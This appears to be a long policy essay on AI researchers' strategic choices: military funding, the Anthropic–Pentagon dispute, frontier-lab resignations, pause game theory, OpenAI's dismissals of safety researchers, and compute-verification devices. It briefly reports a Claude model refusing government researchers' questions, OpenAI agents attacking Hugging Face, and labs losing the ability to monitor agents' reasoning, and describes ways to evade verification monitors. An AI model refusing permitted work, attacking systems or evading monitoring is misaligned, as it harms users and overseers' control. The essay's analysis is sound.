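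The warning gives researchers a reason to consider how their work affects colleagues. One military grant changes almost nothing, but researchers in a field that depends on military money will find it harder to argue against government restrictions on its papers and foreign students. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that universities oversee military funding as strictly as many already oversee industry funding, with clear rules about which projects are acceptable, but don't ask them to refuse it. Under such rules, a university would probably approve basic alignment research that researchers could publish, and scrutinize a project to improve a weapon's targeting much more closely.

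Researchers who would rather not take military money can seek civilian funding. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has assembled £27 million for alignment research with partners including OpenAI and Microsoft. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and has announced the first 60 grants. That is fewer than one grant for every 13 applications, so civilian funders are probably turning away good projects that an agency like DARPA could support.

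### Project Maven and the power to refuse

A single researcher who turns down military work rarely stops it, but a large group of employees sometimes can. In March 2018 Google's staff learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to interpret drone video. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that about 3,000 of them signed a protest letter in April. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles for its use of AI. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

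The employees changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. How much this counts against the protest depends on how easily those contractors could replace Google. The employees also wanted to keep their own work out of drone strikes, and they did.

A boycott of a university worked in the same year. Fifty researchers refused to collaborate with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because they feared that its new center, run with an arms company, would develop autonomous weapons. The institute soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. Like the NeurIPS boycott in 2026, this one required little sacrifice from the people who joined it and threatened something the institution valued.

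Belfield explains such successes by the bargaining power of AI workers. Companies couldn't easily replace people with such rare skills, so some specialists with little experience earned between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. Firms like Google also depend on public goodwill, unlike a defense contractor such as Palantir, which depends on a few large clients. AI workers were also willing to act. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed nondisclosure agreements.

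This power can disappear quickly. Suppose that replacing a specialist costs a company $500,000, and that a military contract would earn it $10 million in profit. The company loses money on the contract if more than 20 specialists resign over it. If replacing a specialist later costs only $100,000 and the contract would earn $50 million, more than 500 would have to resign to make it unprofitable. Belfield expected universities to train many more AI specialists, and doubted that a larger community would stay as united. AI systems that can write code may further weaken the workers' position by doing some of their work.

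*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) argues that researchers and engineers at AI companies are geopolitical actors, whether or not they think of themselves that way. AI companies now make decisions that states once made, and the people who design their systems influence those decisions. Reis doubts that regulation alone will restrain the companies, because governments want the power that AI gives them. Most of these workers are more accurately called potential actors, since an engineer whose objection changes nothing at the company has no effect on relations between states.

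Reis also reports that resistance to military work seems to have lessened, though this rests partly on news reports and other material that hasn't been through academic review. In another sign of change, OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in early 2024, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues note. Workers at Google and Amazon have still campaigned against their employers' contract with Israel. Less protest also doesn't necessarily mean that workers have lost power. Some may have decided that defense work is justified after Russia's invasion of Ukraine or as competition with China grew.

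Employees can also find it hard even to discuss the question. *Design Concept* (Reis, 2026) proposes a workplace exercise in which employees make choices in an invented geopolitical story, then discuss those choices with colleagues. Reis assumes that some workers have little freedom to act on their conclusions and that employers may discourage this kind of reflection. Nobody has yet shown that the exercise changes what people build.

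### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest dispute so far over military uses of AI began with Anthropic's leaders rather than with a protest by its staff. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputes. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analyzing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

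In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

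On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were understandable but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military supply chain, or perhaps use an emergency law to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

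The government had a serious argument. In a post reported in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". On this view, voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not the head of a private company. The Pentagon also feared that lives could be lost if a model refused a request during an operation. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

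Anthropic's argument about reliability is stronger than its argument about surveillance. A supplier knows the limits of its product, and people would expect an aircraft maker to object if an air force wanted to fly a plane in conditions the plane couldn't handle. The surveillance argument is partly a judgment about what the law ought to be, which is more clearly a matter for elected politicians. But a company can leave that judgment to politicians and still decline to take part in surveillance. The Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, and its punishment of Anthropic is the hardest part of its conduct to defend.

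Two courts have disagreed about that punishment. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with a company it called a danger to national security. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate blacklisting under a law that defines risk more broadly. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The California ruling still blocks the wider measures, but the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own contracts.

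The appeals court held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company can't alter the model afterward. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. The court did not require hostile intent on Anthropic's part, though the dissenting judge would have. The ruling gives the Pentagon legal support for excluding a company whose model might refuse too much. An alignment researcher who teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests may therefore make it safer for the public but lead the Pentagon to treat it as a security risk. China's regulator, by contrast, punishes companies whose models refuse too little.

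On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings that favored the executive.

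Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic on March 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Retired senior military officers also filed one, so support for Anthropic wasn't limited to people who object to defense work.

In the 2018 protest over Project Maven, Google's employees asked their own company to give up a contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google used the 2026 brief to defend a competitor's right to set limits, which did not commit their own companies to the same limits. The Pentagon can avoid one supplier's limits by buying from another that doesn't impose them, so employees who want the limits to be effective would have to persuade their own employers to adopt them too.

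## Frontier labs: whether to stay when a rival may build the same system

Employees who can't persuade their company can leave it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and left the AI industry. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he had changed companies because he considered Anthropic more cautious. Many of his former colleagues share his fears but stay, often because they expect a rival to build the same systems without them.

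### Coxon's resignation

Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reprinted the seven posts in which Coxon explained his decision. He wrote that both companies were racing toward superintelligence that could improve itself, and were "gambling with our lives". He expected that AI systems could soon hack anything and acquire real power. He added that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

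Coxon thought the two companies kept going for different reasons. Many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. Coxon argued that rushing to solve alignment would require extraordinary confidence that no better course was available, and said that a private company shouldn't make that decision.

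He proposed that American labs agree to slow down together, which he thought had become more realistic since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He doubted that anyone was on track to prevent a global race, and said that doing so might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asked researchers at the labs to call for different conditions instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway".

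Coxon's warning was mostly a prediction. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he could not have seen much of how it behaves under pressure. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which makes it hard to argue that he was promoting the company, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

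Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, had left Anthropic in February for more personal reasons. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes a letter in which he warned that the world was in peril. According to Gizmodo, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself as well as in the company, and wanted work that let him keep his integrity. Someone can leave for that reason even if it changes nothing at the company, whereas Coxon's reasons depend much more on what companies and governments will do next.

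### Why others stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from current models low. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

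Coxon and Hubinger therefore agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. Joe Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic troubled Wei Dai, gives the fullest defense of staying in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written when he was about to join. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks no company has an adequate plan, and that a wiser world would not let any of them, including Anthropic, build superintelligence with current knowledge.

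He joined anyway because he thinks a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying the most capable models, publishing alarming results, setting an example for the industry, and supporting regulation with unusual credibility. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that this comparison may mislead, since Anthropic's staff would be doing something else, perhaps something better. He also thinks a person can do good at a company that does harm overall, if their own work counteracts that harm.

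One reader thought Carlsmith's essay made a full case against taking the job, and that he would do more good lobbying for a treaty. A person can consistently want an industry stopped and still join its most careful company, provided the industry will carry on regardless. The point about lobbying is harder to answer. Carlsmith was unsure whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and chose not to explain his thinking about the alternatives.

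Nicholas Carlini faced a similar choice between Anthropic, a new security nonprofit and a university. He chose Anthropic mainly to influence the design of large models before the company deploys them. That reason holds whether or not a rival is close behind, so it is more reliable than one that depends on a forecast about China.

The companies themselves rely more heavily on the argument about rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. According to The Straits Times, the company reasoned that if it paused alone, less cautious companies would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since called for the whole industry to slow down. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon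 Musk agreed with him.

### Whether China would build it anyway

The argument against stopping alone has three premises:

1. A rival is close enough to build a similar system soon.
2. The rival will carry on whatever this lab does.
3. The rival will be less careful with the system, or will use it for worse ends.

The rival may be another American company, but the argument has the most political influence when the rival is China. Willison (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that authoritarian governments might build models more powerful than American ones.

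On the first premise, Chinese labs are close behind American ones. The usual comparison uses *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap between the countries' best systems may be wider, because American labs have stronger models that they haven't released.

If American labs stopped, how quickly China would overtake them depends on how Chinese companies have kept up so far. One method is *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. American labs have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

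Willison notes that Amodei has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Amodei may be right, but his company would also benefit commercially from a crackdown. Distillation also cannot be the only reason Chinese labs have kept up, since innovations from DeepSeek and Alibaba have changed practice across the industry.

Distillation helps a company catch up with a stronger model much more than it helps the company get ahead. Suppose that Chinese labs are three months behind and could reach the current American level in three months, partly by distilling public models, but would then progress at half that speed because they had no stronger model to copy. If every American lab stopped for six months, Chinese labs would end up about a month and a half ahead. If distillation made no difference, they would end up three months ahead. The more Chinese labs depend on distillation, the less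 ground American labs would lose by pausing, and the more an American researcher who speeds up progress at home also speeds it up in China.

These figures also show that Chinese competition is a much better argument against a long pause than against a short one. A lab that is three months ahead can spend six weeks on extra safety tests and still be ahead. Its lead makes the system safer only if the lab uses some of that time for safety work.

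Nobody outside China can be sure whether Chinese labs would carry on regardless. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in 2025 of working toward superintelligence. But American executives say the same things while also calling for a slowdown, so wanting to build AGI doesn't rule out accepting limits. The Chinese government also has considerable power to impose them. Its regulator already makes companies test their chatbots for forbidden political content, and could demand other tests if the government feared losing control of AI.

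The evidence on which country's labs are more careful is mixed too. In its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to both Chinese companies it assessed, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. But no company got better than a C+, and the index depends heavily on what companies publish about their safety work. It supports the claim that Chinese labs disclose less, but it is weaker evidence that an American lab in a hurry would build superintelligence more safely than a Chinese one, especially when Anthropic's head of alignment science says there is no plan for building it safely.

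Some critics think that people in the industry use China as an excuse. Coxon told Axios that sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing ahead. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that one camp in AI safety calls superintelligence inevitable because of China, capitalism or a lack of regulation, and concludes that its own company or country should build it first. Refuting the claim about China might not change this camp's conclusion, because it has other possible reasons.

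Yet Coxon takes Chinese competition seriously. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on an interview in *The Wall Street Journal*, reports his view that companies will inevitably compromise on safety while they compete with each other and with rising Chinese firms. He sees this competition as a reason to end the race by agreement. The critics are most convincing about the third premise, because a country gains little by winning a race to build a system that nobody can control.

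### What one departure changes

The effect of leaving also depends on how well the lab can replace the researcher. If the next hire would be 90% as productive, leaving removes a tenth of one person's output. At a lab with 1,000 equally productive researchers, that is 0.01% of the total, or about 53 minutes of progress a year if progress is proportional to output.

This leaves out the time it takes to fill the job. If the post stays empty for three months, the company loses a quarter of the first year's work and then a tenth of the rest, or about a third in total. That is still tiny for a large company. Joseph Rotblat's departure from the bomb project likewise did not noticeably slow it.

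People with scarce skills are harder to replace. If the best available replacement would be only half as productive, the lab loses five times as much as in the first example. A lab can also lose more when people leave as a group than when the same people leave separately, because it runs out of good candidates. If 100 of the 1,000 researchers left and each replacement were 90% as productive, the lab would lose 1% of its output. If the replacements averaged only 60%, it would lose 4%, or about two weeks' progress a year.

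But the people most likely to leave over safety are those who work on it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. That month the company closed its superintelligence alignment team and moved the team's work into other groups. Such departures may reduce safety research more than they slow the race. This concern doesn't apply to Coxon, who worked on making models more capable.

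Six months earlier, OpenAI's staff had shown how strong a collective threat can be. After the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign, and Altman returned. AI workers can evidently change who runs a frontier lab when nearly all of them want the same thing, but far fewer than 95% of them want to stop building AI.

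Replaceability also weakens some arguments for staying. A safety researcher who says that leaving would make no difference, because someone equally good would take over, can't also say that staying does a great deal of good. Both claims can be true only if the replacement would do the same technical work but care less about safety or have less influence. That is plausible for Hubinger, who leads a team and speaks publicly about its lack of a plan, but less so for a junior researcher whom the company could replace from many similar applicants.

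A departure can have a much larger effect through publicity. Coxon's announcement had more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million, and Sharma's had about a million in two days. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

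Lichtenberg attributes much of this reaction to timing. Public opinion had turned against data centers since February, so many people were ready to hear bad news about AI. People also repeat a claim because others are repeating it, whether or not it is true. Coxon's huge audience therefore doesn't show that he was more right than Leike or Sharma, and the next researcher to resign can't count on anything similar. If a resignation has a 1% chance of such an effect, it may still be worth more than the 53 minutes, but the researcher should compare it with what they could achieve over several years inside the company.

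### Two labs deciding whether to pause

The argument about rivals looks different when both labs make it. Suppose two equal labs must each decide whether to pause. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 4, because they have time to make their systems safe. If both press on, each gets 2. A lab that pauses alone gets 1. The table shows one lab's payoffs, with two possible values for pressing on alone.

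| This lab's choice | Rival pauses | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 1 |
| Press on | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If a lab gets 3 by pressing on alone, mutual pausing is stable, because a lab that expects its rival to pause gets 4 by pausing too. Mutual racing is also stable, because a lab that expects its rival to press on gets 2 by doing the same and only 1 by pausing. Both labs prefer mutual pausing but can get stuck racing.

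If pressing on alone pays 5, each lab does better by pressing on whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other presses on. So both press on and get 2 each, though they could have had 4 each by holding back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and promises alone won't solve it, because each lab gains by breaking its promise. Solving it requires something, such as a fine or a legal limit, that lowers the payoff from pressing on by more than one point.

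The game the labs are in depends partly on how dangerous they think the system is. Suppose that building it alone is worth 6 to a lab if the system stays under control and −4 if it doesn't. With a 10% chance of losing control, building it alone has an expected value of 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5. With a 30% chance, the expected value is 3. If the other payoffs stay the same, mutual pausing becomes stable once the chance exceeds 20%. Two executives could therefore disagree about whether cooperation is possible simply because one puts the danger at 10% and the other at 30%. Safety researchers can change which game the labs are in by producing convincing evidence of danger, without negotiating with anyone.

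When pressing on alone is worth 3, the right choice depends on how likely the lab thinks its rival is to pause. If *p* is that probability, pausing is worth 1 + 3*p* on average and pressing on is worth 2 + *p*, so pausing is better when *p* is above 50%. A researcher who puts *p* at 60% should therefore urge the lab to pause (2.8 versus 2.6), while an equally ethical colleague who puts it at 40% should help the lab press on (2.4 versus 2.2).

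Acting on the gloomier view can make it true. Suppose two labs each believe there is a 40% chance that the other will pause. Both press on, and each sees the other do so and concludes that it was right to expect a race. Yet both would have paused if they had put the chance at 60%. Researchers who tell journalists and politicians that China or OpenAI will never slow down therefore influence the outcome as well as predict it.

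Some rivals would continue whatever other labs did, and the right response to them is different. Carlsmith considers the view that Anthropic should act as it would want every lab to act, which would mean dropping out. He rejects it because some companies' stated beliefs and aims suggest they would continue even if everyone else had agreed to stop. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic has given much the same reason for staying. This researcher considers the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless, would welcome a global halt lasting decades, and would probably quit if many people at other labs felt the same way.

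That condition came closer to being met in July 2026, when frontier lab employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that the letter had 1,224 signatures within about a day and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. One signer later guessed that the nearly 1,400 people who had signed by then were 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. Altman also said that companies might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

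Such statements should only slightly raise a researcher's estimate of the chance that American rivals would join a pause, because an executive gives up little by favoring a slowdown that starts only when everyone else slows down. OpenAI's decision to stop training its latest models for two weeks in August is better evidence because the company gave something up, though its lead is much longer than two weeks. A promise from Altman is also weak evidence of what Moonshot would do, and an agreement that covered Chinese labs would probably have to be between states.

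A joint pause is less likely with more labs. If a lab has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of pausing, the chance that all four pause is only 41%. The game's payoffs also include only what happens to the labs, although everyone else would share the danger. That is a strong reason to agree with Coxon and Carlsmith that private companies shouldn't settle the matter among themselves.

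### Whether insiders should speak against the race

Researchers who stay could at least help labs trust one another by saying publicly that they would prefer a coordinated halt. In 2025, some safety advocates proposed making this a norm. Under their proposal, lab safety researchers who think the race is unacceptably dangerous would say so openly, press their employers to let colleagues do the same without punishment, and tell the public if the employers refused. People outside the labs would admire those who spoke and doubt the motives of those who kept quiet.

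Under this proposal, a researcher could keep working for the lab and even want it to win, as long as they made clear that they would rather everyone stopped. In the game, this would raise other labs' estimates of *p*. It would also help politicians, who may reasonably assume that experts who were really frightened would say so. One supporter had heard several elected officials reason this way.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that a ban was not politically realistic and that smaller measures were more promising. The researcher thought a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce its author's influence inside the company. Employees who criticized the race on podcasts would probably lose permission to speak to the media, but probably not their jobs. The researcher thought an internal memo would do more good, and would have been shocked if more than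 50 lab employees took part. A supporter answered that even a dozen respected people at one lab would change what their colleagues felt able to say.

The number of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that the skeptic underestimated how many employees would speak. But the letter asked for much less than a ban, and two companies endorsed it, so signing was fairly safe. The proposal to doubt the motives of people who stay silent has a worse problem, which is that some of them disagree. One OpenAI employee who answered the proposal thought that superintelligence was very unlikely to kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades and that a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits. A norm that treated silence as suspicious would pressure such people to misstate their views.

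Experts may also lose the public's trust when they speak outside their field. A former physicist who now works for a campaign against superintelligence advises AI experts to avoid commenting publicly on unrelated political disputes. People who agree about AI may disagree about other issues, and AI companies can use an expert's party politics to discredit the expert's warnings about AI. Critics replied that experts who kept to their specialties in recent years have lost trust anyway, and that people usually guess an expert's politics.

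Experts can follow the advice and still warn people about the race, as the physicist wants them to. But AI researchers know some parts of the race much better than others. Hubinger is well placed to say that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but he has no special knowledge of how the Chinese government would respond to an American pause. The reasons are the same ones Neel Nanda gives for distrusting researchers' views on strategy. A researcher who separates the two kinds of claim will lose less credibility if the forecast about China turns out to be wrong.

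### The dismissals at OpenAI

The risks of dissent became harder to judge in early October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had recently criticized the company or the industry in public. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but so had OpenAI's chief scientist, so signing it can't have been the reason for Wang's dismissal.

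Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints the company's statement of October 9. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

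According to a *Wall Street Journal* report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to that researcher to disappear. A week later, the company dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

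The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that a manager had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve that ability, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

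The three also denied being the source of a news article about OpenAI's new model designs. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it to an executive.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages would fit a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. A company has a legitimate reason to protect its model designs, particularly if it fears that rivals in China will copy them. But an outside safety evaluator would need to know about designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more harshly because they were troublesome.

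The effect of the dismissals on the three's former colleagues depends more on what those colleagues can learn about the reasons than on which account is true. If employees knew that the three had sent secret designs to an outsider, they could avoid doing that and keep criticizing the company. Without any details, a cautious employee may avoid outside evaluators altogether. thezvi argues that OpenAI can undo this only by convincing its staff that the safety advocacy had nothing to do with the dismissals, but accepts that the company may have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining. In the meantime, the dismissals weaken the case for staying to influence a lab from within, because employees can do that only if they can disagree and keep their jobs.

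In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. It later reported a pilot in which staff from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's. It has also told its employees to share information with them except in listed categories such as model designs, so a researcher who wants to tell METR about a problem can check the list first.

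## Verification: research chosen to make an international AI agreement possible

METR can examine Anthropic's models because Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access. The American and Chinese governments trust each other much less. Each would hesitate to limit its own AI companies if the other might secretly carry on, because a country that held back alone would do worst, like a lab that pauses alone in the two-lab game. Each would want to inspect the other's data centers, but an inspector who can see everything about a training run may also be able to steal the model.

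Verification research looks for ways to check compliance with an agreement without exposing secrets. Researchers have a strategic reason to do this technical work, whereas in most of the earlier cases they had strategic reasons to withhold or abandon something. *Pacing the Frontier* called for such work because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI progress deliberately (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

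*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared AI work is what it claims to be, that this work follows the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. A country that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations with the first three checks but only 30% of hidden data centers, the country will hide a data center and face about a 30% chance of being caught.

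### Counting and locating chips

Chips are easier to count than code or data, and very few companies can make the best ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could therefore record each new chip at the factory and track it to a registered data center. Baker and colleagues consider tracking chips less technically demanding than the other methods.

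Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million could be unaccounted for, enough to fill ten data centers of 100,000 chips each.

Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that look too large for its small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling that looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In a test, one program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

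A state could also disguise a larger site, or spread a training run over many small ones. How much this matters depends on the limit the agreement sets. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, a hidden site with 10,000 of these chips would need about eight years to exceed the limit of 10²⁷ operations that two published proposals recommend. It would need three days to exceed the limit of 10²⁴ in a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI.

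Limits on training computation will have to fall over time, because better methods keep reducing how much a dangerous model requires. The student's method for halving the computation used in training would also halve the size of the data center that anyone breaking the agreement has to hide.

### Devices on chips and in data centers

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what they are being used for. A chip can contain a security feature that lets it run only approved system software, and this software could sign a record of every job. A stricter version would stop the chip from working without a current license. Either would reveal or prevent undeclared training, unless the state tampered with the chip or built a secret weakness into its design.

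Several companies already sell chips with related features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these would withstand attacks by a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security feature that had a high official rating. Designers often can't repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of this trouble because inspectors can add them to existing data centers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe one that would work as follows:

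1. All traffic between the data center and the outside world passes through the device.
2. The device turns each piece of data into a *hash*, a short code that would be different if anyone changed the data.
3. The inspectors receive only the hashes, which don't reveal the data. The operator keeps the data itself.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which tests whether the declared work really produced it.

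If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. If only one in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3%, so the method is much better at catching large violations than small ones. The device would also scramble the timing of the traffic and the unused parts of its addressing information, where a cheat might try to hide messages. It would stop the results of secret training from being sent out through monitored cables, but it wouldn't stop the training itself, and guards would still have to watch for someone carrying the results out of the building. The device is only a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

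Another kind of device measures the electric current a chip draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single chip. Software learned the current's pattern during permitted work, such as answering users' prompts, and raised an alarm at anything else. Kimpson then hid short bursts of training among the permitted work. The software caught all 188 scored bursts, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, though inspectors could ignore most alarms that involved only one chip.

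The test used a small model and an operator who didn't adapt to the detector. Inspectors must first record some permitted work to set the alarm's sensitivity, and Kimpson found that an operator could weaken the detector by secretly training a model during the recording. About 90 seconds of training, added to 28 minutes of recordings, made the software miss every sample of one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong.

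### Re-running parts of a training run

Inspectors could check whether a model came from the data its developer declared, which a power sensor can't show. They could ask for the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. They would then repeat the training for a few randomly chosen intervals on chips they trust, and see whether they got nearly the same result. This could expose a developer who claimed to have used only harmless text but had added prohibited material on weapons.

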